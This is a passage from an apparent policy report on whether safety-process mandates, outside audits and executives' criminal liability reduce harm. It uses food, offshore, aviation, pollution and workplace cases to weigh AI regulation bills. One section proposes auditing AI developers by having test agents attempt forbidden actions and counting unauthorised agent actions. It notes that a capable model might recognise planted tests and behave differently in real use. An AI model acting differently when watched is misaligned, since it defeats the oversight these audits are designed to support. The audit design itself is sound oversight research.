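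Outbreaks are few and vary greatly in size, so this result is less secure than it looks. In 1999 contaminated orange juice from one company made several hundred people ill. One or two such outbreaks before the rule could account for much of the apparent improvement. Many producers had also begun pasteurising their juice after the 1996 outbreak, before the rule took effect.

The juice rule also required more than a plan. Juice makers had to use a treatment that cuts the most dangerous germ in the juice at least 100,000-fold. An inspector can check that target, and AI has no equivalent. NC State Extension's *Juice HACCP (21 CFR Part 120)* explains that juice counts as adulterated if its maker has no working plan. Selling adulterated food is the offence for which a court convicted John Park, the supermarket president, so executives also risked personal prosecution if their firm had no working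 plan. But contaminated juice was already illegal before 2001. The rule added the plan and the target, and they deserve most of the credit for any improvement.

### A standard that firms choose to join

The White House accord is voluntary, so it has more in common with ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a plant's effect on the environment. To get a certificate, a plant reviews its practices, writes an action plan, assigns responsibilities and usually pays an outside auditor. The initial cost can range from $25,000 to more than $100,000. The standard doesn't require a plant to show that it breaks fewer laws, and provides few ways to punish a plant that ignores its own plan.

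In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared 151 certified American plants with more than 3,500 uncertified ones, all major sources of air pollution. They measured how many months each plant spent in breach of clean-air rules in 2000 and 2001, and concluded that certification cut this time by about 25 days a year.

The simple averages were much closer, with certified plants in breach 11.4 percent of the time and uncertified plants 12.5 percent, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from the statistical adjustment, which estimates how the certified plants would have behaved if they hadn't joined. Some adjustment is necessary because frequently inspected plants and plants with middling records were more likely to join. Potoski and Prakash got similar results from other statistical models. They also admitted that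 some of the effect might come from other voluntary programmes that the same plants had joined.

A companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), found that certified plants also cut their emissions more than other plants did. But Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list four studies that found no link between the standard and environmental performance. They suggest that some heavy polluters may seek a certificate to relieve public pressure and get fewer inspections.

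Potoski and Prakash later argued, in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), that the standard's effect depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. Coglianese and Nash similarly concluded, in *Motivating without Mandates*, that the best voluntary programmes depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation, and that even their effects tend to be small. This is discouraging for the accord, because no federal law on frontier AI backs it.

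### Disasters too rare to count

In July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that its safety valve was away for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform had a permit system meant to prevent this. The day shift had filled in a form about the valve, but the night shift didn't know about it. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that workers regularly departed from the permit procedure and that managers had failed to correct this.

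Britain responded in 1992 by requiring a "safety case" for each offshore installation, a document in which the operator identifies the major hazards and argues that it has controlled them. The operator can't run the installation until the regulator accepts the document, so the rule combines a process mandate with clearance.

British waters have not had a platform disaster on that scale since, but this is weak evidence that the rule works. If such disasters would have happened once in 40 years on average without it, there would still be a 43 percent chance of going 34 years without one. Operators also spent heavily on safety after Piper Alpha, and the government moved offshore inspection to a different agency, so any real improvement can't be attributed to the rule alone.

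A regulator's approval of safety documents has not always ensured that equipment was maintained. Between 2004 and 2007, inspectors examined nearly 100 installations whose safety cases the regulator had accepted, and found poor maintenance on many of them, including deteriorated valves and pumps.

A safety case can be inadequate from the start. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the contractors had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified" but presented the job as complete. Everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. Their work served to confirm that assumption, and they missed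 the design flaws that probably caused the fire.

The American rule for chemical plants, adopted after Bhopal, had a different weakness in that regulators rarely checked compliance. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, although the refinery had been under the rule for more than a decade. Federal accident investigators found that the workplace safety agency had made only nine comprehensive inspections under the rule in the previous ten years, none of them at a refinery. Texas City is therefore a poor test of whether hazard planning works, but it shows that a planning rule achieves little without inspectors. Researchers also cannot easily compare accident totals before and after the rule, because the government began collecting detailed accident histories from chemical plants only in the late 1990s.

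### Plans on paper

In a 2003 article, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that many corporate compliance programmes are cosmetic. Courts and regulators reward firms for having codes, training and hotlines because these are easy to see, so firms adopt them. Lawyers and consultants gain from selling more of them. These programmes lower a firm's legal risk without necessarily reducing misconduct, so the law deters less than it would if courts and regulators gave firms no credit for them.

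Krawiec relied on other people's studies, many of them about ethics codes and training. Not finding that such measures worked is also weaker evidence than finding that they failed. One study that did cover safety, published in 2002 by Marie McKendall and colleagues, compared the ethics programmes of about a hundred large American companies with their records of workplace safety violations. Companies with more extensive programmes didn't break the rules less often.

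*Compliance Management Systems* (2021), by Coglianese and Nash, reviews research on the checklists and tracking systems that firms use to follow the law. Firms with certain types of system had fewer violations and managed risks better, but the effects were modest. Coglianese and Nash thought that results also depended on managers' attitudes, the firm's culture and its information technology. A law requiring these systems can't also make managers care about compliance.

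California offers the best comparison between having a written safety programme and following it. Since 1991 the state has required nearly every employer to have a written programme for preventing injuries, train workers, investigate accidents and fix hazards. John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, evaluated the rule in 2012. Inspectors cited employers for violations in about a quarter of inspections, but usually only for lacking the document, which brought an average fine of about $150. In about 5 percent of inspections they looked further and cited failures to train workers, investigate accidents or fix hazards. Injury rates at those workplaces fell by more than 20 percent over the next two years. The researchers found no comparable improvement where inspectors had cited only the missing document.

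Employers cited for serious failures probably had unusually bad years beforehand, so some of that 20 percent may be regression to the mean. Even so, the contrast suggests that the same legal text can have a large effect or almost none, depending on which part inspectors enforce.

### Pressure, promises and responsibility

In a 2010 paper, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American plants regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to plants that looked for their own violations, reported them and fixed them. Plants that accepted were in effect promising to police themselves. Short and Toffel examined which of these plants later complied better.

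Plants were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record. So self-policing helped least at the plants that most needed to improve. The finding about threats is awkward for supporters of mandates, since a mandate also threatens punishment. But the study covered a voluntary promise, so it doesn't show that legal duties to plan fail. It does suggest that a safety framework will help an already careful developer more than a careless one.

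The law can also require firms to make someone responsible for safety. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, studied diversity programmes, but they compared methods that firms also use for safety. They combined federal workforce data on 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had started its programmes. Training managers about bias and evaluating them on diversity did the least to raise the share of white women, black women and black men in management. The broadest gains followed when an employer made a particular person or committee responsible for progress. Training and evaluation also worked better at workplaces that had done this.

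Employers who appoint someone may care more than others, which the statistics can't fully rule out. The data also group supervisors' bosses with chief executives, so the gains may have been confined to junior management. Promotions are visible every year, whereas a safety manager can do nothing for a decade without anyone noticing. Still, the people appointed got results without any threat of prison. They had a defined job and, where federal contract rules applied, a right to "authority, resources, support of and access to top management". The early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required auditors to check for something similar.

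Seven percent of the federal contractors in the sample had never written the affirmative action plan that their contracts required. Plans that are written can help even if their targets are unrealistic. Kalev and colleagues cite a study of 3,091 contractors in which almost none met their own hiring goals, but the goals still had a positive effect.

### The 737 MAX

Clearance is supposed to protect the public from a firm that wrongly believes its product is safe. In the United States, airlines can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. The agency has too few engineers to check every part, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees check on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees worked in a special unit. They acted for the government, but Boeing paid and supervised them.

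Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down by moving the horizontal tail. The software acted on a single sensor, though the aircraft had two, so one faulty sensor could make the aircraft dive.

In the original design, the software could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time, during rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but FAA engineers still had a safety assessment that described the weaker version. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Investigators for the US House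 of Representatives found that at least four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about that test, and that none told the agency.

Meanwhile, the FAA was handing more of the checking to Boeing. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit. By late 2016 the unit had 79 of 91. That year Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA, and 39 percent of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

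A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency sent pilots a warning but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days.

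Delegation doesn't always fail. The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, and between February 2009 and January 2025 no large US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Delegation failed here because the agency let the manufacturer judge a new feature whose dangers its own engineers didn't yet understand, and the employees who did understand them had reasons to keep quiet. The FAA's failure to ground the aircraft in the last few months was a separate problem, because by then it had its own estimate of the danger.

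An official who had to approve an AI model would start from a weaker position than the FAA, which could at least look up the permitted failure rate for each type of system. The FRONTIER Act would improve on Boeing's arrangement in one way, because its verifiers would not be the developer's employees. But a verifier given an assessment written before the developer made the model four times as capable would be as badly informed as the FAA's engineers were. Requiring a new assessment after every major change, with the old and new figures side by side, would address this.

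In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the people in such units and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them, but this didn't ensure that factory workers kept the required records. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Accident investigators found that workers had removed the panel during production and put it back without its bolts, and that nobody had made the required record of the work. Over the following weeks, Boeing failed 33 of the FAA's 89 checks of its production, according to the *New York Times*.

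### Does vetting staff work?

There is little evidence on whether security vetting of staff works. No published study appears to compare insider theft or sabotage at similar organisations with and without vetting. The question is hard to study because theft of secrets is rare, many cases never become public, and governments don't publish the files of people they turned away. Nobody has tested vetting at AI developers.

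The best-known failures of vetting show only that it is not enough. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying. There is no comparable record of the spies whom vetting kept out, so the famous cases make vetting look less effective than it is.

Screening staff is difficult partly because a test for rare offenders can fail far more innocent people than guilty ones. In 2003 a US National Research Council panel considered a hypothetical lie-detector programme for 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. Even with a test more accurate than the panel thought likely in practice, and strict enough to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail. Only one in 200 people who failed would be a spy. An AI developer with 2,000 staff and perhaps one thief would face the same problem.

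Vetting can also become a formality. In 2014 the US Justice Department accused USIS, the private company that carried out most of the government's background checks, of skipping its own quality reviews on at least 665,000 checks, about 40 percent of those it submitted over four and a half years. USIS settled the next year by giving up at least $30 million in fees. Auditors can easily measure this kind of failure by redoing a random sample of checks. For now, the case for limiting how many people can copy a model's weights is stronger than the case for vetting them.

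### Inspection, outside checks and disclosure

California's workplace safety agency selects some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection at random. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported that injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent compared with similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. The inspections covered all safety rules, not just planning rules, but the random selection suggests that the inspections themselves reduced injuries, rather than some quality of the inspected firms.

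Outside auditors may be no better than inside ones if the firm chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there with 473 plants and published the results in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent did when measured independently. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

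The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence available on how to design an AI audit, and it counts against the FRONTIER Act's plan to let developers choose and pay their auditors and verifiers, as Gujarat did for its factories before the experiment. Congress could instead have the Commerce Department assign the verifier, pay it from a levy on developers, and repeat a sample of its tests. Repeating the tests would be harder than in Gujarat, because a model's capacity for harm is harder to measure than pollution, but the auditors' incentives would be much the same.

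Disclosure can work when it reaches people who will act on it. In 2008 Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied a federal rule that made water suppliers report water quality to their customers each year. In Massachusetts, larger suppliers, which had to mail customers the report, cut their violations by 30 to 44 percent. Households can understand a notice about unsafe water, but they would probably make little of a 60-page frontier safety framework. A short table of incidents and missed deadlines would tell them more.

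### What data on AI audits would settle

According to Soltes's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2018), prosecutors, courts and even a company's own managers struggle to tell whether a compliance programme works. Because AI catastrophes are so rare and frontier developers so few, researchers testing whether required processes make developers safer would have to count many smaller failures within each company.

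| What to count | How an outsider could measure it | What would suggest paper compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted violations that monitoring catches | Auditors make a test agent attempt a forbidden action without warning the monitoring staff | The company catches far more in its own announced tests |
| Share of flagged sessions that staff review on time | A random sample of logs | The share jumps just before each scheduled audit |
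| Time taken to fix a problem | The auditor's follow-up visits | The same finding appears two years running |
| Unauthorised actions per million hours of agent work | The developer's logs, with an outside sample | The company's figure falls and the outside figure doesn't |

Planting violations and counting how many are caught would produce results fastest. Suppose a developer's monitoring catches 70 percent of them, and lawmakers want to know whether unannounced audits raise this to 85 percent. About 120 planted violations in audited parts of the company and 120 in the rest would usually be enough to detect the difference. A company could plant that many in a few weeks, while counting catastrophes might take a century.

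The regulator would need to choose at random which teams or products to audit each quarter, because companies would otherwise steer auditors towards their best ones. It would also need figures from before the law took effect. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027, but neither it nor California's law requires developers to report any of the four measures in the table, so nobody is collecting these figures.

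Catching planted violations is only a stand-in for preventing disasters, as killing germs in juice is for preventing illness. Doctors know how the germs cause illness, but nobody has established how far a high catch rate lowers the chance of a catastrophe. A capable model might also notice that a violation was planted and behave differently in a real one. The fourth measure checks for this by counting what agents do in ordinary use. If random audits raised the catch rate and unauthorised actions then fell in the outside sample, supporters of process mandates would have the evidence they now lack. If unauthorised actions continued despite a higher catch rate, developers would have learned only how to pass audits.

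## Do managers who risk prison run safer companies?

Supporters of personal liability expect executives who could go to prison to care about more than passing audits. Testing this requires evidence of how managers behave as well as court records, though people often treat the two as one. Court records show how often prosecutors charge managers and what sentences judges give, but not whether managers who were never charged became more careful, which is the purpose of the threat. Many convictions could leave factories no safer, and a few could be enough to deter thousands of managers.

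### What studies of corporate punishment found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviews research on what stops companies, and people acting for them, from breaking the law. The researchers searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 suitable studies. They sorted the measures into types, including new laws, punishments, inspections and other regulatory policies, and combinations of these, and averaged the results for each type separately for individuals and companies.

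Punishment alone had no clear effect on offending. In the largest group of results on individuals, the average correlation between more punishment and less offending was 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If half of a group of 200 managers faced a greater threat of punishment, and about half of all 200 offended, a correlation of 0.03 would mean that 48 or 49 of the threatened hundred broke the law, compared with 51 or 52 of the others. For companies the average correlation was 0.08, which could also have arisen by chance.

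Combined measures did better, with an average correlation of about 0.10 for individuals and 0.11 for companies. Neither result was likely to be due to chance. In the example, a correlation of 0.10 would mean 45 offenders in the threatened group and 55 in the other.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) drew on 58 studies and reached much the same conclusion. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combined measures reduced offending by both individuals and companies. The researchers recommended consistent inspections, along with some cooperation with the industry or education for it.

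The better results for combined measures give lawmakers only limited support for joining required safety processes with criminal liability. The studies covered various mixes of laws, inspections and penalties, and few of these resemble a safety framework backed by a prison term. The averages for combined measures also come entirely from studies that compared people or companies at a single point in time. A place with strict inspectors, heavy fines and many prosecutions may also have richer companies with newer equipment, which could explain its better safety record.

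Comparisons of this kind can also hide a real effect. Suppose a punished company cuts its violations from 20 a year to 10, while a company that regulators never needed to punish has 4. A researcher who looks only at the later year sees the punished company breaking the law more often, even though punishment halved its violations. Studies that follow the same companies over time avoid this mistake, but there were only a handful. But Simpson and colleagues found that older studies and those with weaker methods tended to report stronger deterrence, so better research might show a smaller effect.

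3ie, which funds and grades research on public policy, gives its highest confidence rating to the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues and its lowest to the shorter article by Schell-Busey and colleagues. Three of the reviewers began an update with *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (2020), but 3ie lists the update as unfinished.

### Asking managers what they would do

Official records miss undiscovered offences, so in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) asked managers how they would behave. The researchers wrote short stories, called vignettes, in which a manager breaks an environmental law, either by ignoring an order from the environmental agency or by releasing a toxic substance into a local waterway at far above the permitted level.

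The researchers varied the details at random. The company was either healthy or losing ground to foreign competitors, and in some versions the manager's boss had asked him to do it. Some versions gave the company random audits, a hotline or ethics training, and some said it had dismissed, reprimanded or ignored earlier offenders. Each reader rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to do what the manager did, and estimated how likely they would be to face arrest or a lawsuit and how much trouble that would cause them.

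The researchers analysed 237 responses from 161 people. In about 70 percent of the responses, the reader saw no chance of acting like the manager. In the rest, readers were more willing to ignore an order than to release poison.

Readers who expected personal legal trouble were less willing to offend. Each step up the researchers' scale of expected punishment was associated with 43 percent lower odds of being willing, which would correspond to a drop from a 30 percent chance to about 20 percent. Fear of losing colleagues' respect or a job was associated with a similar reduction. The association was weaker and less consistent for threats against the company. Audits, hotlines, ethics training and the dismissal of earlier offenders made no significant difference.

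This apparent advantage of personal liability over company controls may not be causal, because the researchers assigned only the controls at random. Each reader supplied their own fear of arrest, and a law-abiding manager may both assume that offenders get caught and refuse to offend, without the first causing the second. The comparison also understates the effect of the controls, because a sentence about a hotline in a story can't have the effect of a real colleague who might use one. The scale combined arrest with lawsuits, so it can't show what the prospect of prison adds.

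The sample was small and possibly unusual. Three of the 48 manufacturers the researchers approached agreed to take part, and one later withdrew. The other readers came from a mailing list, and only about 12 percent of those who received the letter logged in to the survey.

Managers who expected the offence to help their careers were more willing to commit it, whatever punishment they feared. Among managers who saw no career benefit, the predicted probability of offending was 31 percent for those with a low fear of informal consequences and 6 percent for those with a high fear. Among managers who put the likely career benefit at five out of ten, it fell only from 47 percent to 30 percent. The difference between these drops may be due to chance, but it fits the earlier example of the executive with a launch bonus. Simpson and colleagues suggest that companies should reward managers for compliance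 as well as profit.

### What certainty means for an executive

Nagin's conclusion that certainty of punishment deters more than severity rests on studies of ordinary crime, in which "certainty" mostly means the chance of getting caught. Executives' punishment is uncertain for different reasons. After a mine explodes, everyone knows who ran the company, but investigators may not collect enough evidence, prosecutors may not charge the chief executive, and a jury may not convict her. A legislature can therefore make punishment of executives more certain by paying for investigators or by making fault easier to prove.

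*The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* describes a puzzle. In theory, managers should be among the easiest people to deter, but companies respond less to legal threats than the theory predicts. One likely reason is that the person who sets an impossible deadline is rarely the one who skips a test to meet it, so the threat of punishment and the temptation to break the rules fall on different people.

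Executives may also misjudge their chance of being punished. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* reports that would-be offenders largely underestimate their chance of being caught and punished, though that research is mainly about street crime. By contrast, Simpson and colleagues describe earlier surveys in which managers expected the authorities to discover corporate crimes and expected the consequences to be serious, particularly when prosecutors targeted individuals. If managers overestimate the danger, a law that prosecutors rarely use could still deter them, at least until their lawyers tell them how rare convictions are.

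### British directors in court

Britain has a long record of convictions to study. Section 37 of its workplace safety law, in force since the 1970s, applies to directors who consented to an offence or neglected their duties. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, brings most of the cases.

| Year | Directors and senior managers prosecuted | Convicted |
|---|---|---|
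| 2005/06 | 10 | 5 |
| 2010/11 | 43 | 35 |
| 2018/19 | 29 | 23 |

The earlier figures come from HSE's answers to a solicitor's freedom of information request, which the trade magazine SHP reported in *More senior managers prosecuted for health and safety failings* and a later article. HSE warned that the figures might not be completely accurate. Over the same period, prosecutions of ordinary employees fell from 37 in 2006/07 to eight in 2010/11, according to SHP. Part of the rise may reflect a decision to prosecute managers instead of workers, without any change in how either behaved.

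Individuals are harder to convict than companies. In one year, courts convicted 34 of the 46 directors and senior managers prosecuted, or 74 percent, compared with about 95 percent in safety cases generally, according to Kingsley Napley's *Increased prosecutions of individuals and more prison sentences*. The law firm says that most companies plead guilty, while individuals are more likely to fight the charges, and it suspects that jurors are more reluctant to convict a person than a company.

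Few of those convicted go to prison. Of the 23 people convicted in 2018/19, nine received custodial sentences, ranging from a suspended term to 10 months, according to SHP. HSE secured 361 convictions of all kinds that year, down from 672 three years earlier (British Safety Council, *HSE flags fall in convictions for safety breaches as concern*). Directors and senior managers therefore accounted for only a small share of these convictions.

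About 147 workers died in accidents in Britain in 2018/19. If every section 37 conviction had followed a death, there would have been about one conviction for every six deaths and one custodial sentence for every sixteen. A director's true odds of either after a death were lower, because some convictions followed injuries or dangerous conditions. The executive in the earlier launch example faced a one in four chance of prison after an incident, and would wait for the tests if that worried her enough. At one in sixteen, she would wait only if she valued a year of freedom at about $24 million or more. Her odds of prosecution might be higher than the average British director's, because a disaster at a frontier AI developer would attract far more attention than a fall from a roof, but she would also have better lawyers, which might lower her odds.

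It is much harder to say whether section 37 made companies safer. Between 2005/06 and 2010/11, convictions rose sevenfold and worker deaths fell from about 215 to about 175. But deaths had been falling since the 1970s, and the 2008 financial crisis shut down many building sites, where deaths are common. Most of the directors convicted in 2010/11 were also convicted over accidents from earlier years, so any effect on other directors should appear later.

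The research that HSE commissioned doesn't answer this question. A literature review for the British safety authorities found that enforcement was effective in making firms comply, according to Brightmine's *Education or enforcement*. Yet in 2003 HSE was considering more emphasis on education and persuasion, while acknowledging that it had too little evidence for this to be more than a belief. Wright (2005), in *An evidence based evaluation of how best to secure compliance*, sorted companies into groups and assessed which "levers" influenced each and by how much. This is sensible, since a threat that frightens the owner of a small building firm may have little effect on the board of a multinational, but it doesn't isolate how making directors personally liable affects safety.

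*Making Companies Safe: What Works?*, a report summarised by the European trade union research institute ETUI-REHS, criticised the British government for relying on voluntary guidance instead of giving directors legal safety duties. Section 37 punishes a director for her part in the company's offence. Britain hasn't tried giving directors a duty of their own, which would apply even if the company had broken no rule.

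There is even less evidence from the United States. Under the main federal workplace safety law, prosecutors can bring a criminal case over an unsafe workplace only if an employer's wilful violation kills a worker, and a first offence carries at most six months in prison. They brought fewer than 150 such cases in the law's first fifty years. Employers had so little reason to notice this threat that researchers cannot learn much from it about deterrence.

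### Australia's manslaughter laws

Australia is closer to an experiment because its states and territories created similar offences at different times. The Australian Capital Territory's law took effect first, in 2004, followed by Queensland's in 2017, Victoria's and the Northern Territory's in 2020, and Western Australia's in 2022. By the end of 2024, every state and territory had an offence of industrial manslaughter or something like it, usually with a maximum prison sentence of 20 years or more for an individual.

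The first of these laws appears to have produced no convictions in its first decade. Queensland's first conviction came in 2020, after a reversing forklift killed a worker at Brisbane Auto Recycling. The company pleaded guilty to industrial manslaughter and was fined A$3 million. Its two directors pleaded guilty to a different offence, reckless conduct, and received fully suspended 10-month sentences. In 2022 a Queensland court convicted Jeffrey Owen, who ran a small electrical repair business. He had used a forklift to move a generator that was too heavy for it, and the generator fell on a friend who was helping him. He received a five-year sentence, suspended after 18 months.

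These early cases involved small businesses whose owners worked on site. Owen was driving the forklift himself. The cases show that Australian prosecutors can convict a person who is close to the danger, but they provide little evidence about whether prosecutors could convict a chief executive with several layers of managers beneath her.

No published before-and-after study appears to isolate the laws' effect on deaths. Australia's rate of fatal work injuries was already falling before Queensland's law, from about 3 per 100,000 workers in 2007 to about 1.5 in 2017, while only one small territory had the offence. Anyone who simply compared the years before and after a new law would probably attribute some of that existing decline to the law.

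Work deaths are also too rare to show quickly whether such a law prevents them. Suppose a state has 50 work deaths a year and a new law prevents five of them. The total would normally vary by about seven a year by chance, so a researcher would need about 30 years of data before the law and 30 years after it to have a good chance of detecting the change. If the law prevented ten deaths a year, seven years of data on each side would be enough. Pooling the states would shorten the wait, but all of them now have such a law, so none is left for comparison.

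### Trials for polluters in Germany

Germany is a useful case because its authorities can fine companies but can convict only people of crimes. A study of criminal enforcement there therefore examines the threat of punishment for individuals.

In *Environmental Crime and Punishment*, Almer and Goeschl (2010) used German records and concluded that criminal enforcement deterred environmental crime. Standing trial was one of the strongest deterrents, and mattered more than the probability of conviction or the size of the fine. In *The Sopranos redux* (2015), they studied illegal waste disposal in 44 counties of the state of Baden-Württemberg from 1995 to 2005, and again found less crime where enforcement was more intense.

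Someone accused of a crime loses time, sleep and reputation before the verdict, so prosecutors can make managers careful without winning every case. This supports Slabe's argument that an offence with few convictions could still change an industry. It also means that innocent defendants suffer much of the penalty, which was the reasonable fear behind the fight over California's perjury clause.

In studies like these, changes in how many offences police record can make trials appear to deter offenders when they haven't. Suppose police record 100 waste offences one year and send 50 people to trial, a rate of 50 percent. The next year, 100 offences occur again, but police record only 80, perhaps because an officer is ill, and again send 50 people to trial. The trial rate has risen to 62.5 percent and recorded crime has fallen by a fifth, though nobody behaved differently. Statistical methods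 can reduce this error, but they can't remove it completely when police records are the only measure of crime.

The offenders may also have little in common with executives. In 2020, 38 percent of known environmental offences in Germany were offences against animal protection law, 36 percent were unlawful handling of waste and 12 percent were water pollution, according to Ecornet's *Development and status of environmental crime in Germany*. Many waste cases involve things like an abandoned car or a load of rubble. A person who dumps rubble decides alone and knows what he has done, whereas releasing an AI model involves a committee and disagreement about risk.

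American research on pollution deals more directly with companies, and its findings are less encouraging. Simpson, Garner and Gibbs (2007), in *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?*, found little evidence in company records that either punishment or persuasion deterred violations. Studies of individual plants have more often found that inspections and penalties reduce pollution. Company-wide records may be too broad to show the effect of an inspection at one site.

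### Eggs, peanuts and coal

Three American prosecutions often come up in debates about imprisoning executives. All three followed deaths or mass illness, but prosecutors had to prove very different things in each.

In 2010, eggs from Iowa farms run by Jack DeCoster and his son Peter caused a salmonella outbreak. Officials confirmed nearly 2,000 illnesses and estimated that there could have been as many as 56,000. The company, Quality Egg, pleaded guilty to bribing a federal inspector, selling eggs with false dates and selling adulterated food. The DeCosters pleaded guilty only to selling adulterated food, as responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors accepted that they had no evidence either man knew the eggs were contaminated. The judge still sent both to prison for three months, finding that they knew or should have known about the risk from the dirty conditions on their farms.

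The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut products that made 714 people ill in 2008 and 2009 and may have contributed to nine deaths. Its president, Stewart Parnell, knew that tests had found salmonella in some batches, and the company shipped them with false certificates. In 2014 a jury convicted him of fraud, conspiracy and selling adulterated food, and a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison the next year. His brother, who brokered sales for the company, received 20 years, and the plant's quality manager received five for obstructing the investigation. The customers' financial losses added many years to the Parnells' recommended terms under the federal sentencing rules for fraud.

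Don Blankenship ran Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners in April 2010. Federal inspectors had recorded 549 violations at the mine in 2009, and Blankenship received daily reports on safety citations. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to break mine safety rules and obstruct inspectors, and with lying to investors about safety, but not with causing the deaths. In 2015 the jury convicted him only of conspiring to wilfully break safety standards, a misdemeanour. The judge gave him the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, equal to roughly five days of his reported 2009 pay of about $17.8 million.

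Some of Blankenship's subordinates served longer than he did. The mine's superintendent received 21 months and its head of security three years, for offences that involved deceiving or obstructing officials. The investor fraud charge against Blankenship carried up to 20 years, so under American law he faced far more prison time for misleading shareholders than for endangering miners. Tsetis complains of the same imbalance in AI.

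| Defendant | Conviction | What the law required about the person | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack and Peter DeCoster (eggs) | Selling adulterated food | Power to prevent the violation, with no need to prove knowledge | 3 months and $100,000 each |
| Stewart Parnell (peanuts) | Fraud, conspiracy and selling adulterated food | Knowledge and intent to defraud | 28 years |
| Don Blankenship (coal) | Conspiracy to break mine safety standards | Wilfulness | 1 year and $250,000 |
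| Two directors of Brisbane Auto Recycling | Reckless conduct | Recklessness | 10 months each, fully suspended |
| Jeffrey Owen (electrical repairs) | Industrial manslaughter | Criminal negligence | 5 years, suspended after 18 months |

Prison sentences in these cases were generally longer when the offence required a more culpable state of mind. Among the American cases, the DeCosters received the shortest sentences and Parnell the longest. Blankenship is an exception, because his sentence was limited by the low maximum Congress had set for his offence. The Sanders–Casar bill, which sets a 20-year maximum for reckless conduct, would therefore be unusually severe by the standard of these cases.

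Each conviction is also a case in which deterrence failed, since selling adulterated food and wilfully breaking mine safety rules were already crimes that could bring prison. Managers who were deterred had no accident and no trial, so they don't appear in any list of cases. The convictions therefore can't show whether the threat of prison works in general, but they do show that juries will convict executives and what kind of evidence it takes.

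Some people argue that a famous prison sentence frightens the rest of the industry. The next big American food case is a weak test of this. In early 2015, five months after the jury convicted Parnell, officials told Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, that they had found listeria in its products. Prosecutors later accused its chief executive, Paul Kruse, of having staff remove products from shops without telling customers why. A jury couldn't agree on the fraud charges in 2022, and the next year he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid $100,000. The Parnell verdict apparently didn't frighten every food executive, but we can't tell from one company how the others reacted. Parnell also didn't receive his 28-year sentence until September 2015.

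Accidental deaths in American coal mines fell from 48 in 2010 to 8 in 2016, the year a judge sentenced Blankenship, but most of that drop came before prosecutors indicted him, so the prosecution cannot explain most of it. Deaths had fallen to 20 by 2011, the year after the explosion and three years before the indictment, which was close to the 18 recorded in 2009. The government had also begun surprise inspections of the most dangerous mines in April 2010, and coal output fell by about a third between 2010 and 2016, so fewer miners were at risk. In 2017, the year after Blankenship was sentenced, deaths rose to 15.

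The egg case has a similar problem. A federal rule requiring large producers to take specific measures against salmonella took effect in July 2010, during the outbreak. If eggs became safer afterwards, the rule, the cost of recalling half a billion eggs and the DeCosters' sentences could all have contributed.

### Does the threat need inspectors?

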